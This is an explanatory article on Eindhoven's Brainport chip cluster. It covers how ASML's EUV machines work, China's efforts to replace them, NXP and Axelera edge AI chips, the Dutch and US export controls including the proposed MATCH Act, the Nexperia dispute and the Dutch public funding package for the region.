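# Eindhoven and the Brainport region: AI chips, export controls, university AI research and the Stratumseind sensor street

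## The Brainport cluster and why AI chips depend on it

Eindhoven is a city of about 250,000 people in North Brabant, in the south of the Netherlands. Together with Veldhoven, Helmond and the smaller towns around them, it forms a technology region called Brainport, which is also the name of the agency that promotes it. Two companies there matter to artificial intelligence. ASML, in Veldhoven, builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It is the only company that sells the kind that prints the finest layers of the most advanced AI chips. NXP, in Eindhoven, makes chips for cars, factories and appliances, and some of those chips now run AI models locally.

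ASML and NXP both grew out of Philips. Gerard Philips and his father Frederik started making light bulbs in Eindhoven in 1891, and over the next century the firm expanded into radios, televisions, medical equipment and semiconductors. In the early 1970s its research laboratory, the NatLab, built a machine that projected chip patterns onto a wafer one small field at a time. Philips struggled to make a business of it, and in 1984 put the project into a joint venture with ASM International, a Dutch maker of chip equipment. The joint venture became ASML, which started in temporary buildings beside a Philips office and moved to Veldhoven a year later. It is now the most valuable listed company in Europe, according to Trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). NXP is the former Philips semiconductor division, which Philips sold to a group of private equity investors in 2006.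 Suppliers in the region include VDL, a family-owned Eindhoven manufacturer that builds large parts of ASML's machines.

### From a design to a data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use design software to lay out an AI chip's tens of billions of transistors. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the leading AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Specialists turn each layer of the design into a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at several times its final size.

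TSMC then builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the film (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). It repeats the exposure field by field until the wafer is full. A developer fluid washes away part of the film, and other machines etch the bare areas or deposit new material there. The process repeats for each layer, dozens of times for a leading processor. Roughly one to two dozen of the finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

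After the last layer is made, the chips are tested, cut apart and packaged. The processor is mounted on a common base with stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and the package goes into a server in a data centre. The memory makers also buy from ASML, so its machines are used to make both the processor and the memory. A July 2026 report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator, traced the supply chain to the data centres that Google and Amazon build and the OpenAI and Anthropic models that run in them.

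### How an EUV machine works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres that the previous generation of machines uses. No ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough of it, and almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass. Most of the machine's unusual features result from these two facts.

The machine makes its light by firing droplets of molten tin, each about a third as wide as a human hair, through a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse then heats the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose many of their electrons, and the plasma radiates at the wavelength the machine needs. This happens 50,000 times a second, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank.

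A curved mirror collects the light and sends it on. Glass lenses would absorb the light, so the rest of the path runs from mirror to mirror in a vacuum. Each mirror is a stack of very thin alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, with thicknesses that make the faint reflections from all the layers add up. Even a good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it, so ten reflections in a row leave just under 3% (0.7 to the tenth power). The power of the light source matters so much because nearly all the light is lost before it can print anything.

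The mask must also be a mirror. It reflects light where the circuit pattern requires it and has an absorbing layer everywhere else. A final set of mirrors shrinks the image fourfold and projects it onto the wafer, while the mask and wafer move past the beam in sync. Each sweep covers a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, measures 814 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size the machine allows.

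### The smallest line

Engineers measure the fineness of a pattern by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. In air or vacuum it cannot exceed 1. Immersion DUV machines (deep ultraviolet, 193 nanometres) reach 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the shape of the illumination and corrections to the mask. Engineering can lower k1, but its physical minimum is 0.25 for a single exposure of evenly spaced lines.

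The fourth column below is calculated with a k1 of 0.3 for all three generations of machine. The fifth lists the resolution from ASML's product specifications, and the last gives the k1 that each specification implies.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | ASML's figure | Implied k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
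| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

The agreement is good, with small misses. Immersion DUV does better than the calculation because engineers have had two decades to lower k1 almost to its limit. EUV can still improve with the same optics, and High NA, the newest generation, has the most room to improve. High NA is barely in use. In its January results, ASML (2026) reported revenue for only two High NA systems in the last quarter of 2025. Its optics also halve the exposure field, which is a drawback for AI chips because a processor the size of the H100 no longer fits into one exposure.

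(None of these figures match the "3 nanometre" or "5 nanometre" in the names of chip generations. Those are marketing labels. The tightest wires in a "3 nanometre" chip repeat every 20-odd nanometres.)

A chipmaker without EUV can still go below 38 nanometres by using multiple patterning. In the most common version, the machine prints lines at its minimum pitch of 76 nanometres. The chipmaker coats the sides of those lines with a thin film and then removes the lines, leaving the two side walls of each one standing. This doubles the number of lines and halves the pitch to 38 nanometres. Repeating the process reduces the pitch to 19. TSMC made its first "7 nanometre" chips with immersion machines alone, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made processors for Huawei in the same way.

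Each pattern doubling adds rounds of coating and etching, and further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps. A layer that takes one EUV exposure can take three or four on an immersion machine, so the factory needs more machines for the same output. Each exposure must also align with the last to within a few nanometres, and errors accumulate. If, for illustration, each critical exposure came out right 99% of the time, 82% of the chips would be good after twenty exposures and 55% after sixty. A state that wants AI chips badly enough can pay for this, but a company would struggle to compete with TSMC on the open market.

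### Is ASML a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one supplier controls and that buyers cannot replace for years. A monopoly is not a chokepoint if a competitor could copy the product in eighteen months.

ASML has a monopoly on EUV. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led the lithography market before it, both worked on EUV and gave it up. Nikon still competes with ASML in immersion DUV, though it sells far fewer machines. Since 2023, Canon has offered a different technique, which presses the pattern into the resist like a stamp. It is cheap and can make very fine lines, but the stamp touches the wafer, which makes dirt and misalignment harder to control, and Canon has aimed it at memory chips first. In the United States, a start-up called Substrate announced in 2025 that it had raised $100 million to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It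 had produced test patterns but had no machine for sale.

ASML's own record gives a rough idea of how long a replacement would take. It shipped its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and phones with EUV-printed processors reached the shops thirteen years later, in 2019. The work took enormous sums, some of them from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for it.

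ASML's EUV machines also depend on German and American technology. The German optics maker Zeiss is the only source of their mirrors, because nobody else can make them to the required precision. By the same definition, that makes Zeiss a chokepoint for ASML. In 2016 ASML paid €1 billion for just under a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors. The large laser comes from Trumpf, another German company, and the light source around it comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013. The Al Habtoor Research Centre is therefore nearly right to describe the machine as a union of German optics and American lasers. The American share is one reason Washington has a say in where the machines go.

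China has the strongest motive to work around this dependence, since it has never received an EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by Daily Sabah as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), that scientists in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. The machine, finished early that year, fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, according to TechSpot's summary. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and with parts from older ASML machines. It had made no working chips. The official target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. One of the main obstacles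 was that the team could not match Zeiss's optics.

Little has changed since then. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still not produced any chips by August 2026. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, which was already known (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month, Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots in Tsinghua University, showed a light source that produces just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* estimates that it is three to five years from the market and notes that a light source is not yet a lithography machine. ASML demonstrated 250 watts in 2017, about 17 times as much if both companies measure at the same point in the beam, which is not certain.

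China's progress has been in immersion DUV, where it has begun to produce its own machines, Li (2026) reported in July in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. The programme aims to produce about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025, so even the 2027 target would equal only about a fifth of that number.

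These machines may not be entirely Chinese. The Financial Times reported that the flagship model, from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng, uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Stanciuc (2026) repeats the report in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, but warns that her outlet had not verified it. If the report is true, the programme has avoided relying on ASML but still depends on ASML's supplier. According to the same report, Huawei is funding the effort and pressing chip factories to try the tools. That pressure may matter more in the long run than any single prototype, because new machines improve mainly through use in real factories, and factory managers are reluctant to try them.

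ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the Shenzhen prototype suggests he was a little too confident. Copying a design that is known to work, with people who helped build the original, should take less time than inventing it did. But the prototype has generated light without printing any chips, and ASML's thirteen years of development began at that stage. Chipmakers need a machine that produces enough wafers per hour with a tolerable rate of defects, and neither can be measured until it prints chips. In EUV, ASML meets both parts of the definition of a chokepoint, probably until the end of the decade and quite possibly for longer. In immersion DUV, it is dominant but not a chokepoint, because it has a weak competitor in Japan and a subsidised one emerging in China.

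AI chip production also depends on TSMC, which is about as hard to replace as ASML. If ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers could not add EUV capacity, but the machines already in Taiwan and South Korea would keep printing chips for as long as spare parts and service lasted.

### More orders than machines

AI companies' spending has pushed demand for ASML's machines, which take months to put together, past what the company can build. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from 113 new lithography systems, eight used ones and €3.3 billion of service and upgrades. ASML (2025) reported €7.5 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. The company forecasts sales of €44 to 45 billion for the whole of 2026, up more than a third from €32.7 billion in 2025.

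In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 EUV machines of the 0.33 type and around 130 immersion DUV machines. It planned to increase both by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calculates that this would mean about 85 EUV and 170 immersion systems in 2027, and 110 and 220 in 2028. Customers had begun to back their orders with down payments and had taken virtually all of the new 2027 capacity. The company expected to need no new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), so the expansion does not depend on the new campus it plans in Eindhoven.

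Three months later, in October, Fouquet said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist cautions that interest in a future order is not a sale, and that the shortfall rests on forecasts customers can still revise. If AI investment slows, the gap could close without ASML building any extra machines.

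A shortage does not prove that there is a chokepoint, since memory chips have also been scarce and three large companies make them. A memory buyer can try another supplier and pay more, while a chipmaker that misses its place in the EUV queue can wait, buy upgrades for its existing machines, or use multiple patterning for some layers. ASML's delivery schedule therefore helps determine which chipmakers can expand, and when. ASML also sells the upgrades, which together with service made up 28% of the quarter's sales.

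### Chips at the edge

NXP's chips, by contrast, go into cars, cameras and machines. They run edge AI, which works inside the device rather than in a data centre. A car that checks whether its driver is awake cannot wait for a server to respond, and factory owners may not want camera footage to leave the building.

NXP's i.MX 95 is a typical example. It is a general-purpose processor for vehicles and industrial equipment, with a small AI accelerator on the same chip that performs about 2 TOPS, or two trillion simple operations a second. That is enough to spot a person in a video image or pick out a spoken command, but not to run a language model of any size. To fill this gap, NXP agreed in February 2025 to pay $307 million for Kinara, a Californian designer of separate accelerator chips, and the deal closed that October. Kinara's Ara-2 reaches up to 40 TOPS and can work alongside an NXP processor,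 which lets a device run a modest language model without a network connection.

Axelera AI, a start-up founded in 2021 on the old Philips research site in Eindhoven, takes the same approach further. Moving numbers between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units often uses more energy than the arithmetic itself. Axelera's Metis chip avoids much of this movement by multiplying inside the memory blocks. The company rates it at 214 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 15 TOPS per watt, which implies that it draws about 14 watts.

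Nvidia's H100 is a fair comparison, although Nvidia has since released faster chips. It reaches about 1,980 TOPS in the same 8-bit arithmetic and draws up to 700 watts. It is about nine times as fast as the Eindhoven chip but uses about fifty times the power, so the Eindhoven chip does roughly five times as much computation per watt. The real advantage is smaller, because both speeds are peak ratings and the 700 watts also power the H100's large memory. Performance per watt is still what matters most for a camera on a pole or a battery-powered robot.

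Edge boards matter very little for training AI models. The usual training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, its latest correction and the running averages used to calculate the next one. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes before any data go in. That would fill the memory of fourteen H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each and fast links that let them work as one machine. A typical edge board has a few gigabytes and no such links, because its designers left them out to keep power use and cost low enough for a camera.

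The two halves of the region's chip industry are also less connected than their proximity suggests. Axelera's Metis chip is made on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, which does not use EUV. NXP's newest 5-nanometre car processors do need EUV, but TSMC makes them, and NXP has to wait for capacity there like other customers.

NXP is not a chokepoint for training large models. The clusters that train them run on processors from Nvidia, Google and a few others. In its own markets, NXP competes with Infineon, Renesas, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments and Qualcomm. If NXP's deliveries stopped, model training would continue, but some carmakers would be in trouble within weeks because approving a substitute chip for a car can take years.

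## Who decides what ASML may sell to China

ASML cannot ship its better machines to China without an export licence, and the Dutch minister for foreign trade decides whether it gets one. American officials have pressed for most of the restrictions the minister applies. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would let the United States decide wherever the Dutch government refuses to adopt American restrictions. Congress had not voted on it by 5 December 2026.

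### Licences, agreements and foreign reach

Export controls usually work through national licences. EU law lists goods with both civil and military uses, and each member state decides on licences for its own exporters. A member state may add goods to the list for reasons of public security, as the Dutch government has done with chip equipment.

Allies can also agree on what to control. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states, including Russia, draw up a common list by consensus. Because a single member can block a change, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held their own talks on chip equipment in January 2023 and reached an understanding that they never published. Such an agreement binds companies only after their governments write it into national rules.

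The United States has two rules that restrict what companies in other countries may sell, a practice called extraterritorial control. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers foreign goods made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. The other rule covers foreign goods whose American parts exceed a certain share of their value, normally 25% for sales to China, though the Commerce Department can set the threshold at zero. In 2020 the department used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company whose factories use American tools, from making chips for Huawei. ASML is similarly exposed because it makes its light sources in San Diego.

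### The Dutch list since 2019

The Wassenaar list covers every lithography machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, but the formula for that size uses a fixed k1 of 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres for an immersion machine (193 × 0.35 / 1.35). Immersion DUV machines therefore fall outside the list, although they print 38-nanometre features in practice. Governments that want to control them need their own rule.

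| From | Machines | Who issues the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 (licence withheld) | EUV | Dutch government, under the EU list |
| September 2023 | Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and later | Dutch government |
| November 2023 | Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i, for advanced Chinese factories | US Commerce Department |
| September 2024 | Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Dutch government |
| April 2025 | Certain measuring and inspection equipment | Dutch government |

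ASML's licence to deliver an EUV machine to a Chinese customer expired in mid-2019, and after heavy American lobbying the Dutch government did not renew it. Chinese chipmakers turned to immersion DUV, which nobody had yet restricted.

Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, announced controls on immersion DUV machines in a letter to parliament in March 2023. Her regulation took effect that September. It covered machines that can align successive exposures to within 1.5 nanometres, the quality that matters most for multiple patterning. This included the NXT:2000i but not the NXT:1980i, which aligns them to within 1.6 nanometres.

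In October 2023 the US Commerce Department closed that gap itself. It set the threshold for American content at zero for NXT:1970i and 1980i machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a single American part brought a machine under American law. The rule exempted countries that controlled the same machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own list, and ASML announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government rather than the American one for export licences.

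For about ten months, ASML needed American permission to ship certain Dutch machines to China. This extraterritorial control ended because the Dutch government adopted the restriction itself. The Dutch minister could again judge individual cases, but American officials had chosen which machines the restriction covered.

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to foreign chipmaking tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Six weeks later the Dutch government announced that it would extend its export controls to measuring and inspection equipment. ASML expected no further loss of business from the change.

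### What the MATCH Act would change

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers all immersion DUV machines, along with some etching and deposition tools. Officials would have to refuse ASML a licence to ship immersion machines anywhere in China. The Dutch government can still approve these exports, and *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) describes the existing limits on the machines as only partial. The bill exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

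The bill would apply a stricter rule to Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese maker of chip equipment. Their factories could not receive any chipmaking tool with American content, including a tool that contains a chip made with American software or equipment. Nearly every modern chip is made that way, so in practice the rule would cover any chipmaking tool with a computer in it.

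The bill also defines servicing broadly, to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. ASML's engineers in Veldhoven would therefore not be allowed to talk a Chinese customer through a fault over the phone.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. American officials would then have to certify either that a country had done so or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to take jurisdiction over the machines exported from that country, refuse licences for servicing them, and forbid sales to the listed Chinese factories. It could control the machines directly or restrict how their makers use essential American components, which for ASML means the light source. If the country later adopted equivalent rules, the department could lift its own.

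In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Freifeld reported for Reuters that it dropped many of the original restrictions after industry protests but kept the countrywide limit on immersion DUV.

| | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
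| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for sales | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Licences for servicing | Refusal | Licence needed, no set policy |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The difference matters most for servicing. The House version would let ASML keep maintaining machines in China if American officials allowed it, while the Senate bill would prohibit that maintenance.

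### From April to the defence bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate bill on 13 April. Both are Republicans, and both had Democratic co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised text by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so their sponsors try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In June Baumgartner submitted his text as an amendment to the House version. In July *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report on the senator's website, described the MATCH Act as part of a package of amendments that senior senators planned for the Senate version. The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the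 move, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version.

Dutch ministers lobbied in Washington in June and publicly rejected the bill in November. On 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it extremely unwise, standing beside French President Emmanuel Macron. The same day, Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) reported that Congress would vote in mid-December and that the bill was almost certain to pass as long as it remained tied to the defence bill. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress. On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH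 Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal to Congress directly.

"Almost certain" is probably too strong, because negotiators can still remove an attached measure before the final vote. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips, to its defence bill. That December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the final text would leave it out. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that passage was not certain but that the cabinet was preparing for it. If the president signed the Senate version at the end of December, the 150 days would end in late May 2027.

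### The sponsors' case and the replies

The argument for the bill is that immersion DUV is good enough to make useful AI chips, that China cannot yet build the machines itself, that allied companies sell China the machines and service them, and that allied governments will not stop this unless they face a deadline.

Huawei's Ascend processors, which Chinese engineers make with multiple patterning, are good evidence that immersion DUV is enough to make AI chips. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, puts the number of DUV machines used in this effort at more than 300, and Chinese purchases between 2024 and early 2026 at over $13 billion. Jetten does not dispute that such chips exist, but says existing agreements already deal with the risk, and his government points out that Dutch export controls are among the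 strictest in Europe. That answer is weak for machines ASML delivered before the rules tightened, because they still print chips. Dutch critics have a better argument, which is that the American government lets Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and this is hard to reconcile with a ban on machines that make worse chips.

China's dependence on foreign lithography is also well documented. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a Washington think tank analysis critical of the bill, estimates that domestic production covers about 1% of China's needs. But Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, overstated this dependence when he said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips", because the machines already in Chinese factories would not stop working as soon as a ban began.

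ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch parliament's letter similarly argues that the United States risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect, as summarised in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor of the MATCH Act who chairs the House committee on China, answers that the Chinese government will build its own industry and drive ASML out of the market whatever happens.

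In December 2025, months before the bill existed, China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, which supports Moolenaar. But a factory manager who can still buy from ASML has little reason to put up with an unproven Chinese tool. A ban would remove that choice, which would probably speed up Chinese toolmaking, as Dassen says, though he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The case against the bill depends on the gain to Chinese toolmakers outweighing the chips China would lose in the meantime, and nobody has shown that it would.

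The claim that allies fill the gap is right for immersion lithography, which no American company makes, but not for China's chipmaking equipment imports as a whole. A House committee found that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' revenue, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Three of the five suppliers counted are American.

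There is very little evidence about what would happen if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, predicts that an end to maintenance could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Lithography machines drift out of adjustment and need parts that only ASML and its suppliers make. But how fast output would fall depends on how many spare parts Chinese companies have stored and how much their own engineers have learned, and outsiders know neither. Critics expect the customers to take some machines apart and copy them, which is plausible because the EUV prototype in Shenzhen contains parts from older ASML machines.

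The need for a deadline is the weakest premise. The Dutch government withheld the EUV licence in 2019 and restricted immersion DUV in 2023 without a deadline. The sponsors could fairly reply that it added the NXT:1980i to its controls only after the Commerce Department had taken control of it, so pressure has worked. But that does not show that a fixed date in law would work better than the pressure American officials already apply, and it might work worse. The Dutch foreign ministry calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. A minister who has said that in public will find it harder to give way than one who can present a new restriction as his own decision.

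The Netherlands used its own rules to control immersion DUV, which is outside the Wassenaar list. The obstacle is therefore political, although CSIS also argues that the Netherlands and Japan cannot legally control unlisted goods on their own.

### The money at stake

Of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, about €24.5 billion came from machines and €8.2 billion from service and upgrades. China accounted for about 33% of machine sales, or €8.1 billion. CSIS puts China's share of total sales at 27%, or €8.8 billion. The difference of about €0.7 billion should be roughly what ASML earned from servicing machines in China. Press reports that China made up "nearly a third" of ASML's revenue seem to have mistaken China's share of machine sales for its share of total sales.

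ASML expects China to provide around 20% of its sales in 2026. If total sales match the forecast of €44 to 45 billion, that would be about €8.9 billion, almost the same as in 2025. China's share has fallen because AI companies' spending has raised sales elsewhere. If the 20% refers only to machines, and service again makes up 28% of total sales as it did in the third quarter, machine sales to China would be about €6.4 billion, and service sales there would be additional.

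IO+ reports estimates that the bill would cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in service revenue, or up to $9 billion if all Chinese sales are at risk. The higher figure is an upper limit because foreign-owned factories in China would remain customers, as would some Chinese factories that use older machines without immersion. Other chipmakers would probably buy at least some of the immersion machines that China could not, since ASML's machines are in short supply. Service revenue is harder to replace because it comes from machines that are already in China.

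Other companies would suffer too. CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's equipment, and CSIS warns that a sudden cut-off would reduce their memory chip output during a severe shortage. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

### Nexperia and the risk of retaliation

Decrees China adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so China could punish ASML for obeying another country's law. The Chinese government could also respond by restricting exports of raw materials. Its dispute with the Dutch government over Nexperia in 2025 is the best evidence of how it might behave.

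Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. It was once part of NXP and now belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company under American export restrictions. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take power over the company's main decisions. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption.

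China's commerce ministry responded within days, barring Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October from exporting finished chips. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, so deliveries to carmakers largely stopped. Honda had to halt production in Mexico.

The case shows that the Chinese government will retaliate quickly against a Dutch decision, even when the damage falls largely on companies from other countries. It is less clear from the case how China would retaliate over ASML. China controlled a step in Nexperia's production that customers could not replace at short notice, but it is a buyer of ASML's machines, and refusing the ones it could still get would hurt its own chipmakers. It is more likely to restrict exports of raw materials. China's response to the earlier Dutch rules was milder. In July 2023, days after the Dutch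 government published its immersion DUV regulation, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, but it took no action against ASML.

China eased its Nexperia export ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and began to allow exports of chips for civilian use. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

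## Public money, university AI research and the stake in Mistral

Dutch politicians usually give two reasons for public spending on Brainport. The first is to keep ASML in the Netherlands, with its jobs, taxes and suppliers. The second is technological sovereignty, the ability of a country or bloc to obtain key technology without depending on others' permission. A policy can achieve one without the other. For example, ASML could stay in Veldhoven for decades while American officials still decided which machines it may sell and European companies still rented American AI models.

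### The threat to grow elsewhere

In late 2023 the Dutch parliament voted to cut a tax break for skilled workers from abroad and to tax share buybacks, and Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party won the general election. Several parties also wanted fewer foreign students. About 40% of ASML's staff in the Netherlands came from other countries. In January 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not bring in the people it needed. He also complained of jammed roads, a shortage of homes and too little room to build.

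After Unilever and Shell moved their head offices to London, the cabinet feared that another company would leave. Ministers negotiated with companies including ASML and NXP in strict secrecy, under the code name Project Beethoven, according to *Cabinet invests 450 million euros in technical talent for Eindhoven region*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e). In March 2024 they announced the resulting package of €2.51 billion up to 2030.

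### What the package pays for

The state contributes €1.73 billion, while the province, the Eindhoven region and private parties add almost €0.8 billion, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine. The Government of the Netherlands gives these amounts by purpose:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transport | €1,058 million (state €718 million, region €340 million) |
| Technical education | €450 million |
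| Housing | €425 million |
| Not itemised | about €577 million |

The itemised money pays for things that become scarce when ASML grows, such as express buses to Veldhoven, a larger station hub in Eindhoven and nearly 20,000 homes on top of the 45,000 already planned. None of it is a subsidy to the company. Colleges and universities in Eindhoven, Groningen, Enschede and Delft share the education money, and after 2030 the state adds about €80 million a year.

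Computable doubted that this would satisfy the chip companies, because their main complaints were about tax. Politicians addressed some of those separately by dropping the buyback tax and softening the cut to the tax break for foreign staff.

The state had made its funding conditional on a contribution from the region, including its businesses. In December 2025 ASML (2025) committed €93 million, about one day of its sales that year, to cycle paths, public transport and a new underground bus station. By then about 50 companies had joined the Brainport Partner Fund, which is to contribute €219 million over twelve years. ASML puts the total for all the region's investment programmes at more than €4.5 billion, of which the state pays about two-thirds.

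### Did the money keep ASML?

The government wrote that it "expects" ASML to go on investing in the Netherlands and to keep its legal and tax base there, but ASML made no public promise to stay in return for the package. The government kept some leverage by saying it would adjust the public contribution if the industry's investment plans changed.

ASML could have moved its legal seat within months, as Unilever and Shell did, and most of its employees would hardly have noticed. Moving the factories would have been close to impossible, because ASML relies on thousands of trained people and nearby suppliers such as VDL to build its machines. Wennink's threat was about future growth, and it was believable because ASML already had large sites in the United States and Asia.

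The best evidence that the package worked is therefore the new campus. Weeks after the announcement, ASML signed a letter of intent with Eindhoven to expand on a site near the airport. This timing fits the government's account, but it fits equally well if ASML had wanted the site all along and used the threat to get better roads to it.

ASML began building its new Eindhoven campus in September 2026. The campus could eventually hold 20,000 workplaces, but Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML begins building new 20,000-workplace Eindhoven campus* that the first phase, due to open from 2029, is for at least 3,000 staff. Most of them will move from ASML's existing sites, and later phases depend on demand for its machines.

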